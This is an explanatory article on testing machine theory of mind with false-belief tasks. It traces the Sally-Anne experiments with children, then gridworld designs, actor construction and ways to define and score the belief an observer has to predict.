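# How artificial agents are tested for false-belief reasoning

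## The false-belief test in psychology and what a machine version needs

The false-belief test in developmental psychology checks whether a child understands that another person can believe something untrue. The child watches a character put an object somewhere, sees the object move while the character is away, and then predicts where the character will look for it. Psychologists treat the answer as evidence about the child's theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their actions. Machine-learning researchers have adapted the test for artificial agents. In their versions, one program acts on outdated information while another watches and predicts its behaviour or beliefs, and the researchers score those predictions.

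### The Sally-Anne story

The best-known version uses two dolls. Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child three questions.

The belief question is "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the transfer. The reality question asks where the marble is now (the box), and the memory question asks where it was at the beginning (the basket).

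Only the belief question is about Sally's mind, but the experimenter needs the reality and memory questions to interpret the answer. A child who looked away while Anne moved the marble will say "basket" to the belief question and seem to pass, but will also say "basket" to the reality question, which shows that she did not know the marble had moved. A child who has forgotten where the marble started cannot work out that Sally will look in the basket, however well she understands beliefs, and her answer to the memory question shows that forgetting was the problem. The correct answers to the belief, reality and memory questions are "basket", "box" and "basket", so a child who gives the same answer to all three gets at least one wrong.

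### Why the belief has to be false

The reasoning behind the false-belief test predates the test itself. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher, and others set it out in 1978 in their comments on a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) restate it with an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket, and one animal predicts that another, hungry animal will search there. The first animal may have attributed a belief to the second, or it may have noticed where the chocolate is and assumed that hungry animals go to food. Both explanations fit the same prediction, so a correct prediction doesn't favor either one. The two lead to different predictions only when the searching animal is wrong about where the chocolate is.

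If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could correctly answer "basket" either by thinking about Sally's beliefs or by reporting the marble's location. According to Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), hundreds of studies have found that children under four fail false-belief tasks but have no trouble with matching tasks in which the character's belief is true. A psychologist who used only the true-belief story would therefore credit three-year-olds with an understanding of belief that they don't show in the false-belief story.

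A failure is harder to interpret than a pass because the test requires more than understanding belief. Bloom and German note that a child must also follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the transfer, remember both locations, and take the question to be about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They also point to a task in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. A machine observer may likewise fail only because it has a poor memory or misreads its input.

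### The original experiments and the age at which children pass

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Children aged three to nine saw two such sketches and pointed to where the character would look. According to the abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original location in both sketches, while 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, because the four- to six-year-olds who made errors had also forgotten where the object started in only about a fifth of cases.

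Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested 61 children with a version designed to be simple enough for autistic children, using two dolls named Sally and Anne. Of the 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 passed (85%), as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome (86%), but only 4 of 20 autistic children passed (20%). The study was about autism, and its sample provides little evidence about the age at which the ability appears.

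The best source on the age at which children pass the false-belief test is *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), which pooled 178 studies with 591 separate conditions. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and at 56 months about 75% of the time. Each extra year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right, though Wellman and colleagues found that the timing differs between countries.

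Nearly all these tasks offer two possible answers, so a child who guesses will be right half the time. Children did significantly worse than that up to about 41 months of age, and significantly better only from about 48 months. So toddlers are mostly naming the place where the object really is, as if the character knew everything they know, rather than guessing. A machine can make the same error, called an egocentric prediction, and scoring must distinguish this error from uncertainty.

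Wellman and colleagues also checked which details of the task matter. It made no significant difference whether the character was a real person, a puppet, a doll, a drawing or a figure on video, or whether the experimenter asked where the character would look, what he would think or what he would say. Some changes did improve children's performance, such as having somebody move the object to trick the character or letting the child take part in the move. But these changes helped by about the same factor at all ages and didn't alter the pattern of improvement with age. These results give mild support to replacing dolls with coloured squares in a machine version, though they come from children and may not hold for neural networks.

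### Tests that need no spoken answer

Infants cannot answer Sally-Anne questions, and neither can a neural network that only outputs predicted movements. Psychologists have developed three ways to test infants without requiring them to answer questions, and each has a rough counterpart for machines.

In an anticipatory-looking test, the experimenter records where a child looks just before a character acts. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, showed 25-month-olds a film of an actor sitting behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. A puppet hid a ball in one of the boxes. In the practice trials, the windows lit up, a chime sounded, and the actor reached through the window behind the ball. In the test trial, a phone rang, the actor turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the scene. The ball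 was removed because children might have looked at a box simply because the ball was in it. The actor then turned back and the windows lit up again. Of the 20 children, 17 looked first at the window behind the box where the actor should have expected the ball. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, did not reproduce the effect.

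The machine counterpart is a forecast in which the observer, before the actor moves, assigns a probability to each action the actor might take next. This is more informative than an eye movement, which picks out only one window, because it also shows how much probability the observer gave to every alternative.

In a **violation-of-expectation** test, the experimenter shows an infant an outcome and measures how long the infant looks at it, on the principle that infants look longer at what they did not expect. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tested 56 infants with a toy slice of watermelon, a green box and a yellow box. An actor hid the toy in the green box. The four conditions varied which box she then believed held the toy and whether she was right. In one false-belief condition, she watched the toy move to the yellow box and closed the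 opening she was watching through, and the toy then moved back to the green box without her seeing. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box she did not believe held the toy.

The natural machine counterpart of looking time is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer assigned to what then happened. If the observer assigned a probability of 0.8 to a step left and 0.1 to a step right, a step left has a surprisal of about 0.3 bits and a step right about 3.3 bits.

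Southgate and colleagues point out a weakness in looking-time measures. A long look shows that the infant did not expect the actor's reach, but not what she did expect. She may have thought that the actor held a particular false belief, or only that an actor who had not seen the object move would search in the wrong place. With two boxes, both expectations predict the same reach. A grid with four possible locations separates them, because an observer who expected only an error would spread its probability over the three wrong locations instead of concentrating it on the object's original one.

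**Active helping.** The way a child helps someone can also show what she thinks that person believes. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) tested this with infants of 16 and 18 months. An adult puts a toy in a box, and the toy is moved to a different box, either in his absence or while he watches. He then struggles to open the first box, which is now empty. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the toy, so the infant can help by fetching it from its new place. If he saw the move, he must want something else from the empty box, so the infant can help by opening it for him. He behaves the same way in both cases, so the right kind of help depends on what he believes.

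A machine version needs an observer that can act, such as a robot that earns a reward when its partner achieves a goal. The evaluator then scores the observer's choice of action. This is closer to what people want from a cooperative machine, but the score combines the ability to predict the partner with the ability to choose an action, and an observer could predict its partner perfectly and still choose badly.

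### From dolls to a grid

The shortest route to a machine version is to tell the story in words to a language model. That no longer reveals much about the strongest systems. Most such developmental tasks are trivial for frontier models when put as text, as Dhole (2026), in *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, notes, and books and websites have discussed the Sally-Anne story at length. The alternative is to build a small world in which an agent really does lose track of something. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, did this in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, line up the steps of that experiment and of similar ones with the steps of the doll story. The correspondence looks roughly like this:

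| In the Sally-Anne story | In a gridworld |
|---|---|
| Sally | The actor, the agent whose belief is in question |
| The child | The observer, the agent under test |
| Sally leaves the room | The actor moves until the object is out of its sight |
| Anne moves the marble | The object changes place |
| "Where will Sally look?" | The observer predicts the actor's next step, its path or its belief |
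| The experimenter marks the answer | The evaluator compares the prediction with what the actor does or believes |

The observer has to see more of the world than the actor does, just as the child sees Anne move the marble and Sally does not. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed their observer the whole grid and every move the actor made. They withheld the actor's preferences and internal workings, so the observer had to infer from earlier episodes which object the actor liked. The child doesn't have to make that kind of inference, because the story makes it plain that Sally wants her marble.

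The machine version still needs control questions. An observer that receives the whole grid as input may fail to register that the object has moved. It would then predict that the agent will walk to the old location and appear to pass, like the child who was not watching Anne.

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with a small grid, a corridor of nine cells. In the diagram, A is the actor, B is a blue square the actor wants, S is a switch it has to touch first, and the brackets enclose what it can see.

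```
cell        1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
start      [B  .  A  .  S] .  .  .  .
later       .  . [.  .  A  .  .] .  B
```

The actor starts in cell 3 and sees the blue square in cell 1. When the actor reaches the switch in cell 5, the square jumps to cell 9, but the actor doesn't see it leave or arrive.

Researchers describe such a world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model in which an agent acts step by step but sees only part of the environment's state. The state is the full arrangement of the corridor, including the position of the blue square. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat eyesight and rewards as properties of the actor rather than the grid, so they can put agents with different eyesight into the same corridor.

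The actor's field of view is the square window of cells it can see around itself. A 5×5 window reaches two cells in each direction, so from cell 5 the actor sees cells 3 to 7. It can't see either end of the corridor, which makes the false belief possible.

The actor's policy is its probability for each possible next action. When the actor is in cell 5 and remembers a blue square in cell 1, its policy might be 0.9 for stepping left and 0.05 each for stepping right and staying put. The square's jump to cell 9 doesn't change these probabilities, since nothing the actor can see has changed. An observer that understands this predicts a step left, while an egocentric observer predicts a step right.

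A policy covers a single step, and false beliefs do not last. The actor walks left to cell 3, sees that cell 1 is empty, turns round and eventually finds the square in cell 9. The successor representation captures this longer story. It is the discounted share of future time that an agent will spend in each location. "Discounted" means that later moments count for less: with a discount factor of 0.9, each step has nine tenths of the weight of the step before. For an actor that always takes the likeliest step, and counting from the moment it stands in cell 5 until it reaches the square, the shares work out as follows, in rounded percentages:

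| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square stays in cell 1 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square jumps to cell 9 unseen | 0 | 0 | 13 | 27 | 27 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Egocentric prediction after the jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 |

If the square jumps, the actor's next step stays the same but its successor representation changes. To predict the middle row, the observer has to account for the actor setting off in the wrong direction and then discovering its mistake in cell 3.

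## Building a world in which an agent comes to hold a false belief

In the corridor example, the actor already wanted the blue square and remembered where it was. To build a working test, an evaluator has to produce both the desire and the memory, then change the world without the actor noticing. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this with a maze in which the actor has to run an errand before it collects the object it wants.

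### The subgoal maze

The maze is a grid of 11×11 cells with up to six randomly placed walls. Four coloured objects and a fifth object, the subgoal, lie in random cells. An episode (one run through one maze) ends when the actor steps on a coloured object, or after 51 steps. Stepping on the subgoal does not end it. The actor earns a reward of 1 for the subgoal and 1 for the coloured object it prefers, but nothing for the other three. It loses 0.005 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall.

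An episode that leaves the actor with a false belief runs like this:

1. The actor passes within sight of its preferred object, say the blue one.
2. It walks on to the subgoal, and the blue object drops out of its field of view.
3. As it steps on the subgoal, the four coloured objects change places among themselves. This swap event happens with a probability of 0.1.
4. The actor heads back to the cell where it saw the blue object.

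The errand serves the same purpose as Sally's leaving the room, because without it an actor that saw the blue object would walk straight there and never lose sight of it. The rewards make the errand worthwhile. In the corridor, an actor in cell 3 that went straight to the square in cell 1 would receive 1 minus the penalty for two moves, or 0.99, and the episode would end. If it touched the switch in cell 5 first, it would receive 2 minus the penalty for six moves, or 1.97.

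The subgoal also fixes when the change happens, so the evaluator knows at which step to compare runs with and without a swap. The actor visits the subgoal whether or not anything moves, so arriving there gives it no hint that something has moved.

Whether the actor sees the swap depends on how far away it is and how large the actor's window is. A 3×3 window reaches only one cell in each direction, and a 9×9 window reaches four. The evaluator controls the distance by making the path from the blue object to the subgoal longer or shorter. In the corridor, where the switch is four cells from the square, the 5×5 actor missed the jump and so held a false belief, but an actor with a 9×9 window would have seen it and had a true belief. This is a good reason to build actors with several fields of view. An observer that encountered only 5×5 actors could rely on the rule that changes more than two cells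 away don't affect the actor, without working out what a particular actor can see.

An evaluator who shuffles four objects should check for two side effects. If all 24 orderings are equally likely, six of them leave the blue object where it was, and the actor's belief stays true. The actor may also see part of the swap. If a green object two cells away suddenly turns pink, an actor that has learned how swaps work can tell that the objects have moved, even though the blue one's old cell is out of view, and it has reason to doubt its memory. The test is cleanest when the swap takes place entirely outside the actor's field of view. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the actor's internal state and next action were unaffected in that case.

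### Why the swap has to be rare, and why the actor has to expect it

Suppose again that all orderings are equally likely. With a swap probability of 0.1, the blue object is still in its old cell 92.5% of the time when the actor leaves the subgoal. Nothing moves in 90% of cases, and the shuffle leaves the object in place in another 2.5%, so going back to the remembered cell usually works. If a swap happened every time, the figure would be 25%, and the memory would not help the actor choose which of the four cells to try first. An actor trained in that world would have no firm belief about where the blue object is, and therefore no false belief about it.

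At the other extreme, an actor trained without any swaps would trust its memory completely, but it would never have found the remembered cell empty. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn more reward, shapes behaviour only in situations like those the network meets in training. The actor could therefore do anything at the empty cell, including standing still until the time runs out, and an observer could not reasonably be expected to predict what it does.

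Rabinowitz and colleagues' actors encountered swaps during training and learned to search again when the object was missing. Swaps were rare, but training ran for more than 100 million steps, which gave the actors plenty of practice. Each episode lasted at most 51 steps, so there were about two million episodes or more. An actor that reached the subgoal in only half of them would have encountered some 100,000 swaps.

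One drawback is that an actor that has learned the odds shouldn't be certain of anything it can't see. Its false belief is more like Sally thinking the marble is very probably in the basket, so a test that treats the belief as all-or-nothing will misdescribe it.

The swap rate in the actor's training is set separately from the rate in the episodes the observer learns from. Rabinowitz's team kept the same actors and trained another observer on episodes without swaps, so its first swap came in the test.

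### Where the actors come from

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 networks with UNREAL, a deep reinforcement-learning method. They combined five fields of view with two kinds of network and two network depths, and trained each of the 20 combinations from 33 random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

Half of these networks had no memory. They chose each action from what was in the window at that moment, so they couldn't hold a belief about an object out of sight. Only the other half are suitable for the false-belief test, because they had a recurrent layer (an LSTM) that carried information from step to step.

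From each set of 33 networks, the team kept the 20 that earned the most reward and randomly assigned ten to train the observer and ten to test it. An actor that walks away from the blue object might have lost track of it or might just be bad at mazes, and keeping the better networks makes the second explanation less likely. The results therefore apply to fairly competent actors and provide less evidence about agents that forget what they were doing.

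The split by seed matters because networks with the same task and training can learn different habits. Some of the memoryless actors with a 5×5 window explored the maze by following the wall on their right, and others followed the wall on their left. An observer tested on the networks it was trained on could succeed by recognising them and recalling their habits. When tested on networks from new seeds, it has to rely on what such actors have in common and on what it has just seen the new actor do.

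The team made 40 actors from every ten trained networks by rearranging the input to give each network four preferences, without further training. An actor receives the maze as a stack of nine grids, one of which marks the blue object, another the pink object, and so on. If the evaluator swaps the blue and pink grids before they reach a network trained to seek blue, it seeks pink instead. The 40 test actors in each condition are therefore ten networks with four preferences each, and they provide less independent evidence than 40 separately trained actors would.

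### Forced paths and natural episodes

Once the maze and the actors are ready, the evaluator has to choose which episodes to use. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose them in two ways.

In the first, they built the scene by hand. The actor has a 5×5 window, prefers blue, and starts where it can see the blue object. The researchers then override its choices and march it to the subgoal along a fixed path, where a swap either happens or doesn't. After that they read off the probability that the actor gives to a step left, back toward the blue object's old cell. Their measure is the percentage by which the swap lowers this probability:

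Δπ = [π(left, no swap) − π(left, swap)] / π(left, no swap) × 100%

If the probability of stepping left is 0.9 without a swap and 0.09 with one, the drop is 90%. If it is 0.9 both times, the drop is zero. As the design intended, the actors' probability of turning back fell dramatically when the swap was no more than two cells away and did not change when the swap was farther off.

Forcing the path lets the evaluator fully control distance, and the result is easy to interpret because left is the best move whenever nothing has changed. But the setup is artificial, since the actor's memory contains a walk that it did not choose and perhaps never would have, and the observer has to interpret behaviour unlike what it learned from. A few hand-made scenes could also favour or hurt an observer by accident.

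The team also ran a natural version. They sampled new mazes, let the actors find their own way to the subgoal, and kept the episodes in which the actor had seen its preferred object on the way. They then split each episode at the subgoal into a matched pair of runs, which had the same maze, actor and earlier steps and differed only in whether a swap happened.

Matched pairs solve two problems. Swaps occur in only a tenth of ordinary episodes, so an evaluator who waited for them would discard most of the data. More importantly, ordinary episodes with a swap take place in different mazes from those without one, and the maze layout could explain any difference in the actor's behaviour. The two episodes in a matched pair are identical until the swap, which rules out that explanation. Developmental psychologists can't make this comparison because they can't return a child to the same state and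 show her a different outcome.

Natural episodes cover the range of situations that actors really get into, but the evaluator has less control over them, so some swap distances will be common and others scarce. The filter is needed to exclude actors that have never seen the blue object. Such an actor can be ignorant of where the object is, but it can't have an outdated memory of it, so its runs would dilute any average. The forced test shows the effect of distance most clearly, while the natural test shows whether that effect persists outside a staged scene, so an evaluator should run both if possible.

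### Checking that the actor is really wrong

Before testing an observer, the evaluator needs evidence that the actor holds the false belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat it as evidence when, after a swap the actor could not see, its policy for the next step is the same as it would have been without the swap.

Finding no difference shows less on its own than it appears to. As in the corridor, the actor has seen nothing new, so a difference could only come from a fault in the construction, such as information leaking past the edge of the window. An actor with no memory of the blue object would also show no difference.

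Two further observations fill the gap. First, the actor turns back toward the old cell when nothing has moved but not when it sees the object leave, so its behaviour depends on where it takes the object to be. Second, when a swap goes unseen, the actor later walks to the old cell, finds the wrong object or none, and changes course. To measure this, the team ran the rest of the episode 200 times from the same moment, because the actor's choices are partly random, and averaged the runs to get its successor representation. In their example of an unseen swap, the successor representation differed between the two branches, as it did in the corridor.

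Contrary to the design's assumptions, trained actors with larger windows were also often slow to respond to swaps they could see. In one episode, the blue object appeared just above an actor with a 5×5 window that wanted it. The actor hardly raised its probability of stepping up at first, but one step later it adjusted sharply, and from then on it went to the object almost every time. An evaluator who looked only at the first step might wrongly conclude that the actor had missed the swap.

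Actors with a 3×3 window, by contrast, reacted strongly at once to a swap in the next cell. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest a reason, which they did not test. An actor with a large window can take a step and still see the object, while a 3×3 actor may lose sight of it after a single move, so training puts more pressure on the 3×3 actor to respond immediately. The rewards may add to the sluggishness of actors with large windows, since the penalty for a wasted step is only 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for the object.

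Both measures are imperfect. The next-step policy can miss a change that the actor has noticed. The successor representation captures the delayed reaction, but it also changes after swaps that the actor did not see. Reporting both is safest. An observer's predictions should also be compared with what the actors did, because an observer that predicts a slow response from a slow actor is right, even if an ideal actor would have turned at once.

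### The key-door world and its scripted actors

Much of this trouble comes from using trained networks as actors, and the alternative is to write the actor as an ordinary program. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) built a gridworld with keys and doors in four colours. Each actor prefers one colour, and the episode ends when it has picked up that colour's key and reached the matching door.

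The key takes the place of the subgoal. In one episode, an actor that prefers red and has a 3×3 window comes across the red door, then finds and picks up the red key. The doors then change places. The actor returns to where it saw the red door, finds a yellow one, revises its belief and starts to search. The swap distance is the distance between the key and the door.

Each actor in this world keeps an explicit record of where it believes every object is, and at every step it has one of three intentions: find an object, go to it or pick it up. Some actors search by walking at random. Others, called hypo-actors (for "hypothesis testing"), guess a location, go there to check, and guess again if they were wrong. Four colours, two ways of searching and four fields of view make 32 types of actor.

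The evaluator doesn't have to infer what a scripted actor believes, since the belief is a variable in the program. The evaluator also doesn't have to train the actor or account for sluggishness, and can label the actor's intention at every step. The drawback is that scripted actors are easier for the observer to learn. There are 32 types, all of which follow rules, while even the ten test networks in one of Rabinowitz's conditions each have quirks that nobody wrote down. A good score on scripted actors could mean only that the observer has learned the script.

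A hypo-actor that hasn't yet found the red door will walk confidently to a cell where it guesses the door is, which looks much like an actor returning to where it remembers seeing the door before the swap. The evaluator therefore has to make sure that the actor saw the door before the swap, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they tested whether an assistant could help an actor with a false belief.

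### Other ways to keep the actor from seeing

Later worlds mostly differ in how the actor misses the change, and several also script their actors. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) puts the swap in a dark room. The actor, again a hypo-actor, starts in a room with several keys, walks through a second room full of distractions, and reaches a third, where the colour of a box determines which key it must fetch. While it walks back, the keys may change places. Only the actor's current room is lit, and the observer can see only the lit room, so neither sees the swap.

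When the actor re-enters the key room, the observer sees the whole room but the actor sees only a few cells. To recognise the false belief, the observer has to remember the colour of the box and compare the keys' current positions with those it saw at the start of the episode. In the subgoal maze, the observer watched the objects move, and the maze's designers named restricting the observer's view as a challenge for later work. The light-room world restricts that view, but a failure there is harder to interpret because it may be a failure of memory alone.

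*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) is based on experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. Two treats, one large and one small, go into two of five boxes and may then be moved, while an opaque wall sometimes blocks the actor's view. The observer watches all of this and must choose the best treat that the actor won't take. Since the wall can go up or come down before any event, the evaluator can create false beliefs without any detour. The evaluator can also separate misinformed actors from uninformed ones, which the subgoal maze tends not to do. Only a misinformed actor, which saw a treat placed but missed a later move, has a false belief. An uninformed actor never saw the treat placed and doesn't know it exists.

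Michelson and colleagues enumerated 296 different orders of events, which grew to 47,040 trials once they varied the timing and the boxes. The full set showed that an actor with false beliefs can still end up at the right box, which a handful of hand-made scenes could easily miss. In one trial, the large treat goes into a box while a wall blocks the actor's view. The actor then sees the small treat go into another box. The wall goes back up, and the two treats are swapped. The actor goes to where it saw the small treat and finds the large one. Everything it believed about the boxes was false, but a fully informed actor would have gone to the same box, so correctly predicting its choice is no evidence that an observer understands false belief. Among trials where the actor has never seen the large treat and is wrong about the small one, 34.5% were accidents of this kind.

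Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda specify in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* that the Standoff actor assumes nothing changes while its view is blocked. Its belief is therefore fully certain, whereas an actor that had learned to expect a swap one time in ten would hold a graded belief. This assumption makes the right answer unambiguous, but it also removes part of the problem that any observer of real agents would face, since people know that things move while they are away.

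Two recent environments place the story in richer settings. *BeliefNest* (2025) stages it in the video game Minecraft, with Sally, Anne and the observer as players and a diamond in place of the marble. In one condition, Sally moves to a spot where she can see Anne transfer the diamond, but the observer can't see where Sally went. An observer that reasons well from what it saw may conclude that Sally holds a false belief when she doesn't, so the evaluator has to decide whether to score its answer against Sally's actual belief or the evidence the observer had. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the test-taker itself creates the false belief, for instance by sending a character to the cafeteria before moving her laptop.

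Researchers can also give an agent a false belief directly, without simulating an event that causes it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who choose among 24 places, such as food outlets and classrooms. Each pedestrian has a list that marks every place as open or closed. All the places are actually open, so each "closed" entry is a false belief, and configurations with false beliefs have three to five of them. The simulator picks an activity, then a suitable destination that the pedestrian believes is open, and sends the pedestrian there by a nearly shortest route.

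This gives the evaluator an exact record of every belief and a new kind of held-out test. Doering and colleagues kept two combinations of false beliefs out of training, much as Rabinowitz's team had done with seeds. But the pedestrians' beliefs are fixed, so the evaluator can't confirm a false belief by watching a pedestrian discover its mistake. The observer also never sees the world change without a pedestrian's knowledge. It has to notice that a pedestrian has stopped going to a place it used to like, and a pedestrian that thinks the café is closed can look much like one that no longer likes coffee.

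## Defining the belief the observer has to predict

The evaluator has to record the actor's false belief in a form that can be compared with the observer's prediction. Evaluators usually assign a probability to each place the object could be, because naming a single location would leave out how sure the actor is.

The actor's belief state, written b, is that set of probabilities:

b(x) = P(the object is at x, given everything the actor has observed so far)

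The probabilities add up to 1. If the object may have disappeared, "absent" counts as one more location. The observer's estimate of b is the predicted belief, written b̂ ("b-hat"), which covers the same locations.

The observer has to predict the actor's belief, b. The object's real location affects b only if the actor has seen it there, and anything that only the observer has seen doesn't affect b. *UserHarness* (2026), a framework for answering questions about what people in a story believe, reduces this to two rules: a change that a person observes updates that person's belief, and an unobserved change leaves it the same. The second rule needs a small correction for actors that expect objects to move. Their confidence in a remembered location falls while they are away, by the same amount whether or not the object really moves.

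### The two-box example

An object is in box A. The actor sees it there and leaves, knowing that the object will move to box B with a probability of 0.1 while the actor is away. The observer stays and sees the object move to B. If we write each belief as (probability of A, probability of B), the observer's belief is now (0, 1), which matches the object's true location. The actor has learned nothing since it left, so its belief, which the observer has to predict, is (0.9, 0.1).

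An observer could go right or wrong in several ways:

| Predicted belief b̂ | What the observer has done |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | Predicted the actor's belief correctly |
| (1, 0) | Picked the right box but treated the actor as certain |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Given no indication of which box the actor favours |
| (0, 1) | Made an egocentric prediction, giving the actor its own knowledge |

In the true-belief control, the object moves the same way but the actor sees it move. The actor's belief becomes (0, 1), and so does the target. An egocentric observer therefore answers correctly, but an observer that always predicts (0.9, 0.1) does not.

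Now suppose the actor leaves and the object stays in A. The target is again (0.9, 0.1), as it was when the object moved, because the actor has observed the same things in both cases. Its belief is false when the object moves and roughly right when it stays, only because the object's location differs. Since (0.9, 0.1) doesn't match the object's location perfectly in either case, graded beliefs need a convention about what counts as false. A simple one is to call a belief false when the object is not in the location the actor thinks most likely.

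The observer may also be unsure what the actor saw. Suppose the actor's belief is either (0.9, 0.1) or (0, 1), depending on whether it was watching. If the observer thinks the two are equally likely, their average is (0.45, 0.55), a belief the actor doesn't hold in either case. A middling b̂ can therefore mean that the observer thinks the actor is uncertain, or that the observer is uncertain about what the actor believes, and the numbers alone don't show which.

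In this example, the set-up determines the belief the observer has to predict, and a scripted actor stores that belief. For other actors, the evaluator can calculate the belief, read it out of the actor's network, infer it from the actor's behaviour or ask people to label it.

### Calculating the belief from the actor's observations

If the evaluator knows the rules of the world and everything the actor has seen, probability theory gives the belief exactly. The result is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that remain after taking the evidence into account. At each time step, the evaluator allows for the ways the object could have moved, then weighs each location by how well it fits the actor's latest observation:

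b_new(y) ∝ P(observation | object at y) × Σₓ P(object moves from x to y) × b_old(x)

The sign ∝ means that the evaluator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the two-box example, the old belief is (1, 0), the possible move turns it into (0.9, 0.1), and no observation follows. If the actor instead heard a thud from the room, the evaluator would multiply each belief by the probability of hearing it, say 0.8 if the object had moved and 0.2 if it had not. This gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B, which rescale to about (0.69, 0.31).

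*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) uses such posteriors to train agents that search for hidden things. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. It has lifted two of the four cups without finding it, so the posterior is one half for each of the remaining cups, 2 and 4. The cylinder is under cup 4. A judge that checked the agent's stated belief against the cylinder's actual location would give half marks to "cup 2 or cup 4", the only answer the evidence supports, and full marks to an unsupported guess of "cup 4". An evaluator who scored b̂ against the actual state of the world would make the same mistake.

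The exact posterior gives the belief the actor ought to have, which may not be the one it has. The 0.1 in the two-box example is the actor's own estimate of how likely the object is to move while the actor is away. If the actor assumes that nothing moves while it is away, as the scripted actor in Standoff does, its belief is (1, 0), however often the object really moves. Using the true probability assumes that the actor has learned it. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes it as a strong one.

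An exact posterior can also contain inferences that a trained actor never makes. In the subgoal maze, if all orderings of the objects are equally likely after a swap, an actor that leaves its blue object behind should assign a probability of 0.925 to the object still being in its old cell. If the actor can see that the green object hasn't moved, a swap becomes less likely, and that probability should rise to about 0.982. A network that never learned this connection would stay near 0.925, and an observer that predicted 0.925 would be right about the network but wrong according to the posterior. The difference between the network's belief and the posterior is much larger when the actor has forgotten where the blue object was.

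### Reading the belief out of the actor's network

For trained actors, Rabinowitz and colleagues obtained the belief from the network itself. They gave each actor's memory layer a second output, the belief head, alongside the output that chooses actions. For each of the four coloured objects and the subgoal, the belief head assigned a probability to each of the 121 maze cells and to "absent".

They trained the head with a cross-entropy loss against the true state of the world. For one object, this loss is the surprisal of its true location under the head's predicted probabilities. Training against the truth teaches the network its beliefs because the head's only input is what the actor has observed.

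In the two-box example, the actor outside the room has the same information whether the object stays (90% of cases) or moves (10%), so the head has to give the same answer in both cases. If it answers (0.9, 0.1), its average loss is 0.47 bits. A more confident answer of (0.99, 0.01) raises the loss to 0.68 bits, and a less confident answer of (0.5, 0.5) raises it to 1 bit. Training therefore pushes the head toward the exact posterior without anyone having to calculate it.

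The observer has a belief head too, but its target is the actor's reported belief rather than the world. Its loss is

loss = −Σₖ Σₓ bₖ(x) log b̂ₖ(x)

where k runs over the objects and x over the 122 outcomes. The choice of target is essential. The observer sees the whole maze, so if Rabinowitz's team had trained its head on the objects' true locations, it would have learned to report where things are. The loss is useful for training but awkward as a measure of error, because it includes the actor's own uncertainty. Even a perfect observer would have a loss of 0.47 bits in the two-box example.

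Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the actor's reported beliefs do not cause its policy. The belief head and the policy are separate outputs of the same memory, so altering the report would not alter what the actor does. The two can also diverge. When the blue object appeared, the sluggish actor with a 5×5 window immediately changed its reported beliefs but hardly changed its next-step policy.

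Sin and colleagues found a much larger gap between report and action in agents built on vision-language models, which take both images and text. Before each action, the agents listed the answers they still considered possible. Before the new training, the models committed to a single answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several answers, depending on the model and the task. An observer that predicted the list perfectly would often have been wrong about what the agent did next.

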